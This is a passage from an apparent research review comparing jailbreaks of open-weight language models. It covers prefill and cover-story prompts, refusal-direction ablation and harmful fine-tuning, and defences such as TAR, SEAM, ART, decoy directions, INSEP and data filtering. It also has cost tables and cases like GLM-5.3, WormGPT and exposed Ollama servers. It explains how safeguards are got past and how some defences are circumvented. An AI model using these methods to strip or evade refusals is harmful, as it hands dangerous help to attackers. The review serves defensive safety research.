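Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and L is low when the attacked copy still gives refusals a higher probability than harmful answers. The aim is to find weights that do not produce harmful behaviour after a short fine-tuning run. A second loss term keeps the model's replies to harmless requests close to what they were.

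The other defence, SEAM, makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. It uses gradients, which are lists of how much a loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. SEAM trains the model to lower the cosine similarity between them:

cos(g_h, g_b) = (g_h · g_b) / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖)

An attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful answers moves the weights by −ηg_h, where η is a small step size. This changes the loss on ordinary answers by about −η(g_h · g_b). If the two gradients point in opposing directions, g_h · g_b is negative and the loss on ordinary answers goes up. The attacker then gets a model that complies with harmful requests but does worse on ordinary ones. SEAM also trains the model directly to refuse harmful requests.

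Neither method trains on an ablated model or on a reply that already has a harmful opening.

### Attacking the protected models without fine-tuning

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered, with and without each defence, on three standard sets of requests.

| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefill | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
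| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

Ablation got many more tries than prefilling in this comparison, where it looks far stronger. Kuo and colleagues ablated each of the model's 32 layers separately at three strengths, and counted a request as answered if any of the 96 resulting versions gave a harmful reply. For prefilling, they used a single generic opening.

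They also reported that a single ablated version, chosen at random, got harmful answers from the SEAM model on only 4 to 5 percent of requests, slightly fewer than the single prefill did. An attacker can do better by first trying the versions on practice requests. The version that did best on those then succeeded on 58 percent of BeaverTails requests and 84 percent of AdvBench requests. It succeeded on only 8 percent of HarmBench requests, but the best five versions together reached 90 percent there. So ablation does defeat SEAM, and with little effort. Nobody ran a similar search for a better prefill, though in the study by Struppek and colleagues, the best prefill strategy worked nearly four times as often as a generic opening.

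TAR seems to resist ablation better, but the evidence is unreliable. For the full search on HarmBench, the paper gives a success rate of 33 percent in one place and 77 percent in another. In a later experiment with a different judge model, ablation succeeded on 83 percent of BeaverTails requests to the TAR model, compared with 26 percent earlier. TAR also lowered the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 68.0 to 47.4 percent, while SEAM lowered it only to 63.0 percent. Some of the TAR model's apparent safety may just be an inability to write a good answer. Kuo and colleagues trained these models themselves, so the original developers' versions might do better.

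*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, the conference version of the paper, concludes that such defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". If "shallow" means that safety training affects only the first few tokens, the low prefill rates on this model only weakly support that conclusion. The ablation results better support a broader claim, that the model still has the harmful knowledge and only its refusals prevent users from getting it.

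### Adding a defence against ablation

Kuo and colleagues then tried their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). During training, the software finds the layer where ablation would make harmful answers most likely and ablates it in a temporary copy of the model. It then changes the original weights in the direction that makes harmful answers less likely in the ablated copy. A second loss preserves the model's normal refusals.

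According to the paper's abstract, the resulting reductions in attack success are 10 to 20 percent, but the detailed results vary more widely. On Gemma 3 1B, ART cut ablation's success rate from 93 to 49 percent when used alone, from 80 to 64 percent on top of SEAM, and from 76 to 55 percent on top of TAR. It also cut the fixed prefill's success rate, from 20 to 5 percent when used alone. But it also made the model refuse 11 percent of harmless instructions, up from none.

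The researchers also compared fine-tuning with ablation on Llama 3.1 8B. The fine-tuning attack used 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. These are the percentages of harmful requests answered after each attack.

| Defence | After fine-tuning | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78.0 |
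| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

ART helped against ablation and did nothing against fine-tuning. TAR helped more against fine-tuning than against ablation. Using both gave some protection against each attack, but an attacker who chose ablation could still get harmful answers to two-thirds of requests.

### Does recovering from a bad opening protect the weights?

Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2's 7B chat model to recover when its answer began with harmful text, and this also helped against other prompt-level attacks. The success rate of an attack that tries many sampling settings fell from 55 to 11 percent on one set of requests and from 84 to 1 percent on another. For an attack that automatically searches for a string of characters to add to the request, the rate fell from 37 to 18 percent on one set and from 66 to 19 percent on another.

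There was reason to hope the training would also protect the model against fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on harmful examples, its predictions changed most at the first few tokens of the reply, and six updates raised the attack success rate from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. If a model can also refuse later in a reply, an attacker has more to undo. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each version answered after various kinds of fine-tuning.

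| Fine-tuning data | Original model | Model with recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5 | 53.9 |
| Harmful answers tied to a secret phrase (tested with the phrase) | 90.9 | 80.0 |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4 | 2.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.8 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 0.9 |

Recovery training worked well against accidental damage, where someone fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose and unintentionally weakens its refusals. It gave only partial protection against deliberate attacks. A model that answers 55 percent of harmful requests does little to stop an attacker, who can also train it for longer.

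Qi and colleagues found a much stronger protection by changing the fine-tuning itself. They penalised large changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens, and the attack success rate after training on harmful examples fell from 88.9 to 4.6 percent. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own computers could impose this penalty, but someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune without it.

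Later work found limits even against prefills. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested prefills of up to 2,500 tokens, far longer than those Qi and colleagues trained on. It found that existing defences weakened as prefills got longer, and that this kind of deeper training gave "only shallow protection". Fine-tuning can also destroy a model's resistance to prefills. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) tried to restore that resistance in models that had lost safety during fine-tuning for particular tasks. Prefills still succeeded 44.5 percent of the time, which the paper reports as substantially better than existing methods for preserving safety.

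### Do defences against ablation stop prompts?

Defenders have tried to make the refusal direction less important or harder to find.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short, formulaic refusals produce a concentrated signal that is easy to remove. They trained three small models on 4,289 longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation, plus 5,711 ordinary examples. After ablation, the original models refused 14 to 21 percent of harmful requests, while the retrained ones refused 91 to 97 percent. Ablation damaged the general abilities of the retrained models more than those of the originals, which suggests that retraining had made refusal more entangled with those abilities.

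These models learn to refuse after writing a paragraph about the topic, so they might also resist prefills. But the paragraph in training is harmless, unlike a prefill that contains an agreement to help. The main experiments tested only ablation, so they don't show whether the models resist prefills.

In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) protected the refusal direction by adding a decoy. They rewired a few little-used units in the model so that harmful requests also trigger a strong signal at right angles to the refusal direction. Suppose the true signal has a size of 3 and the decoy a size of 30. An attacker who subtracts the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones gets a direction whose cosine similarity with the true one is 3/√(3² + 30²), or about 0.1. Deleting that direction removes mostly the decoy, so the model keeps refusing.

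On Llama 3 8B, the decoy defence cut the success rate of standard ablation from 85 to 1.8 percent and of Heretic from 89 to 18 percent. Applying it took about two minutes on one GPU. But an attacker can delete the decoy, measure the direction again and repeat. After up to eight rounds, a version of the defence with several decoys still let through as much as 65 percent of requests, and the best rival defence let through 58 percent. Young warns that such defences may also be less effective against newer edits that do not depend on finding a direction.

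The decoys had mixed effects on prompt-level attacks. They cut the success rate of an automated search for added characters from 27.7 to 1.7 percent, but an attack in which a second model keeps rewording the request fell only from 55.1 to 37.5 percent. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that the added characters suppress the same internal signal that ablation removes, while rewording gets around refusal through the meaning of the request. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this link, since models' activations pointed less in the refusal direction when the models received adversarial prompts. Prompt-level and weight-level attacks can therefore exploit the same weakness, so a defence against one will sometimes help against the other. None of the four prompt-level attacks that Muhamed and colleagues tested used a prefill.

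### Tests with both attacks on the same model

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did include one in *INSEP*, which tested seven defences, including their own, against four kinds of weight edit and a prefill. The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5 7B as average harmfulness scores from 0 to 1, not success rates. ReFAT trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing, and LAT trains it to refuse despite deliberate disturbances to its internal activity.

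| Defence | Standard ablation | Heretic | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| LAT | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.002 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

ART reduced the harm from ablation by four-fifths but tripled the harm from prefilling. Kuo and colleagues, however, found that ART made prefills less effective on Gemma, so its side effects may depend on the model. ReFAT did worse than ART, increasing the harm from prefilling to five times its original level and giving little protection against ablation. LAT nearly eliminated the harm from prefilling but did not make the model less vulnerable to Heretic. Part of LAT's low harm score came from poorer answers, since 13 percent of its replies were not well-formed text.

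INSEP did well against both attacks because its training targets both. One part makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along the refusal direction. It reduces

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of harmful and harmless requests along that direction, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. In the earlier two-number example the averages were 7 and 2. If both variances were 1, d would be 25/2, or 12.5. Bringing the averages to 3 and 2 would reduce d to 0.5, and an attacker who deleted the direction would remove little of the information the model uses to refuse. A separate part of the training uses the method of Qi and colleagues to teach the model to refuse after a compliant opening.

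Brugere and colleagues ran the other defences at their published settings, none of which had a comparable component for prefills, so the comparison favours INSEP. Xie and colleagues also trained against both attacks. Their method deletes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens while training the model to refuse after 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. They report that it cut attack success by about 95 percent across six attacks. These results suggest that one model can resist both attacks, but that a developer has to train for each. Neither team tested whether its defence survives harmful fine-tuning.

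### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these methods are meant to protect refusals in a model that still contains the dangerous information. A developer can instead filter that material out of the training data, so that an attacker gains much less by removing the refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, reports the experiment on biological risks described earlier, in which fine-tuning on 300 million tokens did not fully restore the missing knowledge.

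Filtering has proved much more durable than other defences. According to Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, researchers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the best last only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when other teams attack them. Filtering also took O'Brien's team less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model, although the filter removed many harmless documents too. Still, even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training material may be harder for an attacker, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.

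Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can keep out knowledge of a whole scientific field, but that it gives no lasting protection against toxic language, compliance with harmful requests, or knowledge of some narrower scientific topics. It is unclear whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, because the two rely on much of the same knowledge. Wallace and colleagues found that the filtering used for gpt-oss was ineffective. A model may also infer some of the filtered knowledge from harmless material.

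A user can also put the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them well when the prompt included a text with the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper. Many models can now search the web, so the user may not have to find the text. A model that knows nothing about a field may be worse at finding and judging sources, as human non-experts are, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

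To stop this, the model has to refuse to work with dangerous material that someone gives it. One existing safety method disrupts a model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful content. It blocked such questions in O'Brien's experiments, but stopped working after the weights were tampered with. Filtering therefore limits what a model can recall from its training, but a developer still needs refusals to control what it does with a document, and those refusals are vulnerable to all the usual attacks.

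### When the weights become harder to change

If an attacker is willing to try everything but uses prompt-level and weight-level attacks separately, the higher of their success rates is the one that matters. In the BeaverTails test of the unprotected Llama 3.1 8B, the best prompt-level attack succeeded 20 percent of the time and the best weight-level attack 85 percent. Reducing the prompt-level rate to zero would have made no difference to this attacker.

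If w falls far enough, p matters more. This happened when Kuo and colleagues applied SEAM to a Qwen model with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of BeaverTails requests the model answered.

| Defence | No attack | Prefill | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 27 | 70 | 68 |
| SEAM | 1 | 34 | 16 | 63 |
| TAR | 1 | 2 | 26 | 30 |

SEAM cut the success rate of ablation from 70 to 16 percent, making it less effective than the simple prefill. But combining the two attacks worked much better than either alone, getting harmful answers to 63 percent of requests, only 5 points fewer than on the unprotected model. TAR was slightly weaker than SEAM against ablation alone, but it almost fully blocked the prefill, and the combined attack succeeded less than half as often as it did against SEAM.

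These results cover only one small model and one fixed opening, and TAR's low figures may partly reflect damage to the model. They still show that prompt-level robustness matters more when the weights are harder to change successfully, because the outcome then depends more on whether the model can resist a sentence written at the start of its reply.

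## Cost, skill and reach compared

Someone who wants harmful answers from an open-weight model can get past its refusals by changing the prompt-level configuration, fine-tuning the model, ablating it, downloading a version someone else has modified, or paying a company that runs one. The table compares these five methods. Entries without a source follow from how the method works, and "unknown" means nobody seems to have measured it reliably.

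| Method | Money | Time | Skill | Hardware | Success rate | Loss of capability | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level change | Nothing beyond running the model | Unknown | Little to copy an attack, more to find one | Whatever runs the model, or none through a host | Vonk: 64% (cover story) and 92% (prefill) on GLM-5.3 | Struppek and colleagues: from almost none to 54 points in mathematics | Anyone running the model, and some hosts' customers |
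| Own fine-tuning | Volkov: under $2.50 for a 70B model | Volkov: 45 minutes, plus preparing examples | Choosing examples and settings, and noticing damage | Volkov: one data-centre GPU for a 70B model | Lermen and colleagues: refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% | Lermen and colleagues: none. Hossain and colleagues: 41 points with careless settings | Anyone with the weights and a suitable GPU |
| Own ablation | Arditi and colleagues: under $5 for a 70B model. Vonk: $4,400 for GLM-5.3 | The Irish Times: under ten minutes for Llama 3.3 | NPR: two lines of instructions | Enough memory to load the model | Struppek and colleagues: 78% to 98% in five tries | Young: average change of −4.2 to +0.9 points | Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware |
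| Downloaded modified model | Usually free | Download time | Same as for any downloaded model | Same as the original, or less if compressed | Sokhansanj: 80% of requests on average | Young: under 1 point on average | Anyone who can run it |
| Hosted modified model | Mills: from $20 a month | Unknown, but no installation | Typing a request | Any device with a browser | Unknown | Unknown | Paying customers and trial users |

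The success rates cannot be used to rank the methods, because they come from different models, requests and judges. Prices are easier to compare. For a model of 70 billion parameters or fewer, each method costs at most about $20 beyond the hardware needed to run the model. Cost becomes significant only for very large models.

Skill is harder to put in a table because it depends on how much other people have already done. Struppek and colleagues consider ordinary jailbreaks, once discovered, easier to carry out than prefills but more likely to stop working when a new version of the model comes out. A prefill requires access to the start of the reply, which a chat window does not normally give. The model itself may also reduce the skill needed. *China's new open-source model*, on thenote.app, summarizes reporting that attackers can get GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to explain how to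 bypass its own limitations.

### Paying once or paying for every answer

Changing the weights costs something once, and afterwards each request is easy. With a prompt-level attack, the user may have to work for every answer. If F is the one-off cost and c the cost of each answer, then m answers cost

F + m × c

Suppose it takes two minutes to write a prefill, run the model and read the reply. If a prefill works one time in five, an answer takes five tries, or ten minutes, on average. Suppose also that ablating the model takes an hour, and that the ablated model answers on the first try, in two minutes. Getting m answers then takes 10m minutes with prefills and 60 + 2m minutes with ablation. The two times are equal at 7.5 answers, so ablation is faster for anyone who wants eight or more.

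This result depends heavily on the opening's success rate. At 92 percent, an answer takes about 2.2 minutes, and the user would need about 345 answers before the time saved made up for the hour spent on ablation. With a ready-made modified model, F is only the time to find and download the file, so using that model can be the quickest choice even for a single question. But someone already running the original model may not know that the modified one exists, or may not want to spend an evening downloading it.

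These numbers are invented and leave out the time needed to learn either method, but they illustrate why someone with one question might reasonably choose a different method from someone setting up a criminal service.

### Prefilling and ablation on the same models

Struppek and colleagues compared prefills with ablated versions of three of their models. They sent each ablated model the same 179 harmful requests five times, without a prefill, and counted a request as successful if any of the five replies was harmful. The table shows the results alongside the percentages for the original models with prefills.

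| Model | Ablated, 5 runs | Original, best strategy, 5 openings | Original, any of 115 openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2 | 32 | 75 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6 | over 90 | 97 |
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning skipped in the original) | 98.3 | 92 | 100 |

The paper's conclusion that ablation roughly matches prefilling holds in the last column, where the attacker can use every strategy and gets 23 times as many tries. With five tries each, ablation led by 46 points on Qwen3-Next Thinking and by about 6 on gpt-oss-120b, while the two were about level on Qwen3-Next Instruct. Prefilling would probably do a little worse than this for a real user, who would not know in advance which strategy was best.

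A prefill written for a particular model can match ablation. The one tailored to Qwen3-Next Thinking reached 84 percent when the researchers also cut the model's reasoning short, compared with 78 percent for the ablated version. A different edit could score higher than 78 percent, though, since Young found that different people's edits of the same model can leave very different numbers of refusals.

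A reply can count as harmful but be of little use, so the researchers also compared quality. For each request, they took the most helpful reply from the ablated model and from a successful prefill, preferring longer replies. GPT-5.2 then chose the better of the two on clarity, completeness and depth. It judged each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the reply that came first.

| Model | Judge preferred the prefilled reply | Judge preferred the ablated model's reply |
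|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.9% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 14.2% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 7.8% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, tailored prefill | 28.5% | 71.5% |

The selection favours prefilling, because the best of up to 115 replies will tend to look better than the best of five even if the typical reply is no better. The results for the two Qwen models are more convincing because the ablated versions won despite this disadvantage. The result for gpt-oss is harder to interpret. Its prefilled replies may really have been better, or the larger number to choose from may explain the result. Struppek and colleagues also mention damage from the ablation as a possible cause.

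The paper calls this comparison preliminary. Neither the judge nor anyone else checked whether the instructions were correct, so a long, confident reply could have won despite containing a mistake. For Qwen3-Next, at least, someone who wants detailed answers has a reason to change the weights even after finding a prefill that works.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. According to Vonk's summary of the results, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release publicly. On a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent and Mythos Preview on 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved none.

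These attacks needed little human effort. One researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. In another session, a smaller version of the model turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. At the developer's prices, that run would have cost $20.40. But the supervisors were professional security researchers, and a novice might not have known what to target or what to do with the result.

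GLM-5.3 normally refuses a direct request to attack a critical system, but Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. Vonk gives the figures for each technique, based on 50 runs each. The last column adds a 95 percent confidence interval, which assumes the runs were independent.

| Technique | What the attacker does | Model complied | Confidence interval |
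|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story | Tells the model that this is an authorised security exercise | 64% | 50–76% |
| Prefill | Writes the start of the model's reasoning, as if it had decided to go ahead | 92% | 81–97% |
| Ablation | Edits the weights to remove refusals | 100% | 93–100% |

The prefill failed in only four of 50 runs, so its gap with ablation could be due to chance. The cover story was clearly weaker, but it requires only a text box. A user can also retry either attack. If attempts were independent, at least one of two prefills would succeed 99 percent of the time, and at least one of four cover stories 98 percent of the time. For this model, an attacker gained little extra compliance by changing the weights.

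Fasano and colleagues report that none of the attacks succeeded against Claude, but only the cover story allows a direct comparison of the two models' training. Claude refused when Anthropic tried it. The prefill and the ablation were impossible because, as Vonk explains, Anthropic's interface does not accept the prefill and nobody outside the company has the weights. Anthropic also sells a competing product and ends its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. That is a reason to look for other measurements, though these attacks are simple enough for anyone with the hardware to repeat.

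### What it cost to remove the refusals

Vonk calls the removal method abliteration and puts its cost at about $4,400, for about 2,200 GPU-hours. Afterwards, GLM-5.3 refused between 2 and 12 percent of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90 percent, and did no worse on science questions. In a separate test, the edited model complied in all 50 simulated attacks.

This is much more than ablation would cost if it only involved recording activations and editing matrices. If the cost grew in proportion to model size, Arditi and colleagues' estimate of under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model would come to about $54 for GLM-5.3. Most of the 2,200 hours probably went on trying different edits and checking the results. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, the basis for the $1,200 figure.

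The same reasoning suggests that the rough estimate of $1,900 for altering Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, was too low. Scaling Anthropic's figures by model size gives around $4,500 for an experienced team and $16,000 for a first attempt. These estimates are only a guide because fine-tuning and ablation are different methods, but they fit the general pattern that experiments cost far more than the final run.

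Few attackers will ever pay these sums, because modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release, as Vonk notes.

Z.ai had tried to make the release safer. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. The company also held the weights back for two weeks after launching the model on August 14, to finish its safety work. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for a delay before.

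Fasano and colleagues nevertheless describe GLM-5.3 as "released without meaningful safeguards". The model did have safeguards in the ordinary sense, since it refused more than 90 percent of plainly harmful requests. They object that simple techniques, including one that any user could type, bypassed the refusals.

### The US government's assessment

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. CAISI called the model "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", as Vonk reports, but put it about four months behind the best American models on a combined measure of hacking ability. On ExploitBench, the Chrome test that Anthropic also used, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1 percent and the best American model scored 100 percent. On another test, ExploitGym, the scores were 9.4 and 44.4 percent.

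Anthropic's success rate on ExploitBench was only 12 percent, or 50 of 410 attempts. Anthropic counted complete exploits in single attempts, while CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success. The extra attempts cannot explain the whole gap between their results. Even if every attempt at every task had the same independent 12 percent chance of success, at least one of three would succeed only 32 percent of the time. Partial credit, or some difference in how they ran the model, must account for the rest.

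Both tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so the scores measure what a model can do for someone who has already got past its refusals. An ordinary customer of an American company would not get that version. An attacker can get GLM-5.3 to behave almost as if its safeguards were off by adding a cover story.

CAISI had also assessed the previous model, GLM-5.2, released in June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at that time, with hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6 from February, again a lag of four months. The assessment rated the model's safeguards and security as "mixed". Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as comparable American models, which also matters to attackers who want to automate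 many attacks.

### Why studies rank the attacks differently

Kuo and colleagues found ablation far stronger than prefilling, Struppek and colleagues found them about equal, and Anthropic found ablation slightly stronger. Much of this disagreement comes from how many tries each attack got.

| Study | Tries for prefilling | Tries for ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Kuo and colleagues | 1 opening per request | 96 edited versions per request |
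| Struppek and colleagues | 115 openings per request | 5 runs per request |
| Anthropic, as reported by Vonk | 50 runs, counted singly | 50 runs, counted singly |

Suppose one prefilled opening works 20 percent of the time and one ablated version of the model works 60 percent of the time. With a single try each, ablation is more likely to succeed. If the attacker has 23 openings and one ablated version, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one try works is 99 percent for prefilling and 60 percent for ablation. With one opening and five ablated versions, the chance is 20 percent for prefilling and 99 percent for ablation. Only the number of tries differs between these three cases. Real tries are not independent, which makes the swings smaller, but they can still reverse the order.

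Counting tries equally would not make the comparison completely fair, because a try involves different work for each method. Trying another prefill means writing a short piece of text and reading another reply, and the user may have to repeat the search for the next request. Making another ablated version takes more computing, but a program can create and test it unattended, and a good version also works on later requests.

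Generating many replies also helps a user less than it helps in a study, where researchers use a judge to pick the most helpful of 115. A user can recognize a refusal and try again, but a novice who receives 40 different sets of instructions may have no way to tell which are right. An expert could choose among them but would need the model less. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would give people with a stated level of skill an hour with each method and count the usable answers they obtained.

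### What criminals have used

Laboratory tests cannot measure how many people would complete the steps a method requires. The limited evidence about what misusers have done gives some idea of which methods they choose.

*Malla* (2024), by Lin and colleagues, was the first systematic study of criminal AI services. It covered 212 services offered in underground markets for jobs such as writing phishing emails, building phishing websites and generating exploit code. The services ran on only eight models. Some used models without safeguards, while others sent requests to ordinary hosted models along with jailbreak prompts. The researchers recovered 182 of these prompts. So both prompt-level attacks and modified models were already in commercial use, and customers did not need to understand how either worked.

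The team's next study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, focused on the models. To find those without effective safeguards, the researchers used a map of connections covering 17,104 models and the datasets used to train them. A model trained on a dataset of harmful answers, for instance, is probably willing to give such answers itself. Starting with 1,218 known examples, their software identified 11,598 models without effective safeguards. The researchers tested a random 84 of these, and all complied with harmful requests, so the true error rate is unlikely to exceed about 4 percent.

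Not all of those 11,598 models have had refusals removed. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, with more than 19 million downloads, is a base model that never had safety training. People download base models for many ordinary purposes, including research and further training, so its download count is very weak evidence about misuse.

The researchers also looked for products built on these models. They identified 188 web applications through seven directories of AI tools and found that 52 ran on models without safeguards. They found another 229 such applications on GitHub, mostly for unrestricted chat. Many of the web applications offered erotic role-play, while others helped with hacking or wrote malicious code. One of the role-play applications, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

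On three underground forums, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 32 listings related to models without safeguards. Some experienced members taught beginners to build their own replacements for paid criminal chatbots and gave them scripts to do it. This help reduces the skill a newcomer needs, but 32 listings is a small number. The study also started by looking for models without safeguards, so it is unsurprising that it found people using them. It cannot show how many others were using prompts on unmodified models.

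WormGPT provides some evidence of that. The original, a criminal chatbot that appeared in 2023, closed within months, but other sellers adopted the name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold as WormGPT and got them to reveal their system prompts, in which the sellers had told the models to ignore their usual restrictions. One ran on xAI's commercial model Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The seller of the Mixtral version may also have fine-tuned it. The Grok version must have relied on prompts, since its seller had no access to the weights.

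PromptLock used an unmodified open-weight model. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, but it was later found to be an experiment by researchers at New York University. The program sent hard-coded prompts to gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, and the model returned short scripts to list, inspect, copy and encrypt files. Backup software does most of the same things, so little in any one request would prompt a refusal. Because it was an experiment, PromptLock is evidence that ransomware can work this way, but not that criminals were using it. It also suggests that some misuse requires no attack on the safeguards, because the user can divide a harmful job into requests that look harmless.

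### Exposed servers

In January 2026, the research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys reported finding about 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama across 130 countries. Nearly half could call outside tools, which would let a model take actions as well as write text. At least 201 had a system prompt with instructions to drop the model's safeguards.

That is roughly one server in 900, but the share of users who want a model without safeguards could be higher. The scan could read a server's stored settings but not the requests that people sent, so it would have missed anyone who put the same instructions in an ordinary message or used a prefill. People who leave a server open by accident may also differ from those who are trying to hide what they do.

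A stranger who finds an exposed server can use the model on it without owning a GPU or opening an account, and the server's owner may never notice. The stranger can normally write the system prompt and the user's message, and often the start of the reply, so most prompt-level attacks are possible. The number of people who do this is unknown.

### Why private use leaves so little evidence

Someone who misuses a hosted model sends every request to a company's computers. The company may have the text and time of each request, along with an account name, a payment record and a network address. As thenote.app points out, the company can detect and ban such users. It can also count them, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic can publish reports on misuse of their own models.

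When someone runs a downloaded model, the request and the reply exist only on that person's machine, so the developer never sees them. Many programs keep no lasting record unless the user saves the conversation. Hugging Face may have a record that somebody downloaded a file, but not of what they did with it, and copies on other sites make even the download hard to trace. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that a third of the models it identified had also spread to five other platforms.

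The result of misuse seldom identifies the method either. A phishing email looks the same whether it came from a jailbroken hosted model, a prefilled open model, an ablated open model or a person with no AI. PromptLock was unusual because its prompts were inside the program, where investigators could read them. An attacker who generates code beforehand and deletes the conversation leaves no such evidence.

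The absence of known attacks is weak evidence of safety. Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that, by October 6, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but investigators often take longer than five weeks to understand an attack, and they may never learn which model the attacker used.

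The missing evidence also distorts the comparison between methods. Researchers can count modified models by the thousand because each is a file with a name, a download count and a public page. A prefill is a sentence that disappears when the program closes, so researchers find prompt-level attacks only when a seller advertises them, a server is open or a program contains the text. Prompt-level misuse could therefore be much more common than misuse of modified models and still look rarer in the published studies.

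### A rough estimate of reach

The available counts do at least suggest that far more people use models with safeguards removed than remove the safeguards themselves. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of modified models by September 2025, while 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published an original modified model by March 2026. Even if each user made 100 downloads, which is probably far too many, there would be 431,000 users, or about 400 for every publishing account.

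Some people modify a model and never publish it. If only one in 100 published, about 105,000 people would have modified a model, and users of ready-made models would still outnumber them by four to one. Nobody knows the true proportions, and most of these people may have had no harmful purpose. But only quite extreme assumptions would make removing safety training oneself as common as downloading a model with it already removed.

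Nothing similar is possible for prompt-level attacks, because there is no count of people who have tried one on a downloaded model. A very large number of people could try one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone had 38.4 million downloads, and everyone who runs it can edit its prompt. Many more people use open-weight models through a website or an app, where they can at least try a cover story. No study has measured how many of them would try one, or how many would look for a modified model if it failed.

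## Whether a cheaper or stronger attack makes prompt-level robustness pointless

The argument that prompt-level robustness is pointless has two premises:

- A person who wants harmful help takes the easiest route that works.
- Routes through the weights stay open, whatever a developer does about prompts.

It concludes that closing the prompt-level routes only moves people to the weights, where they get the same harmful answers as before.

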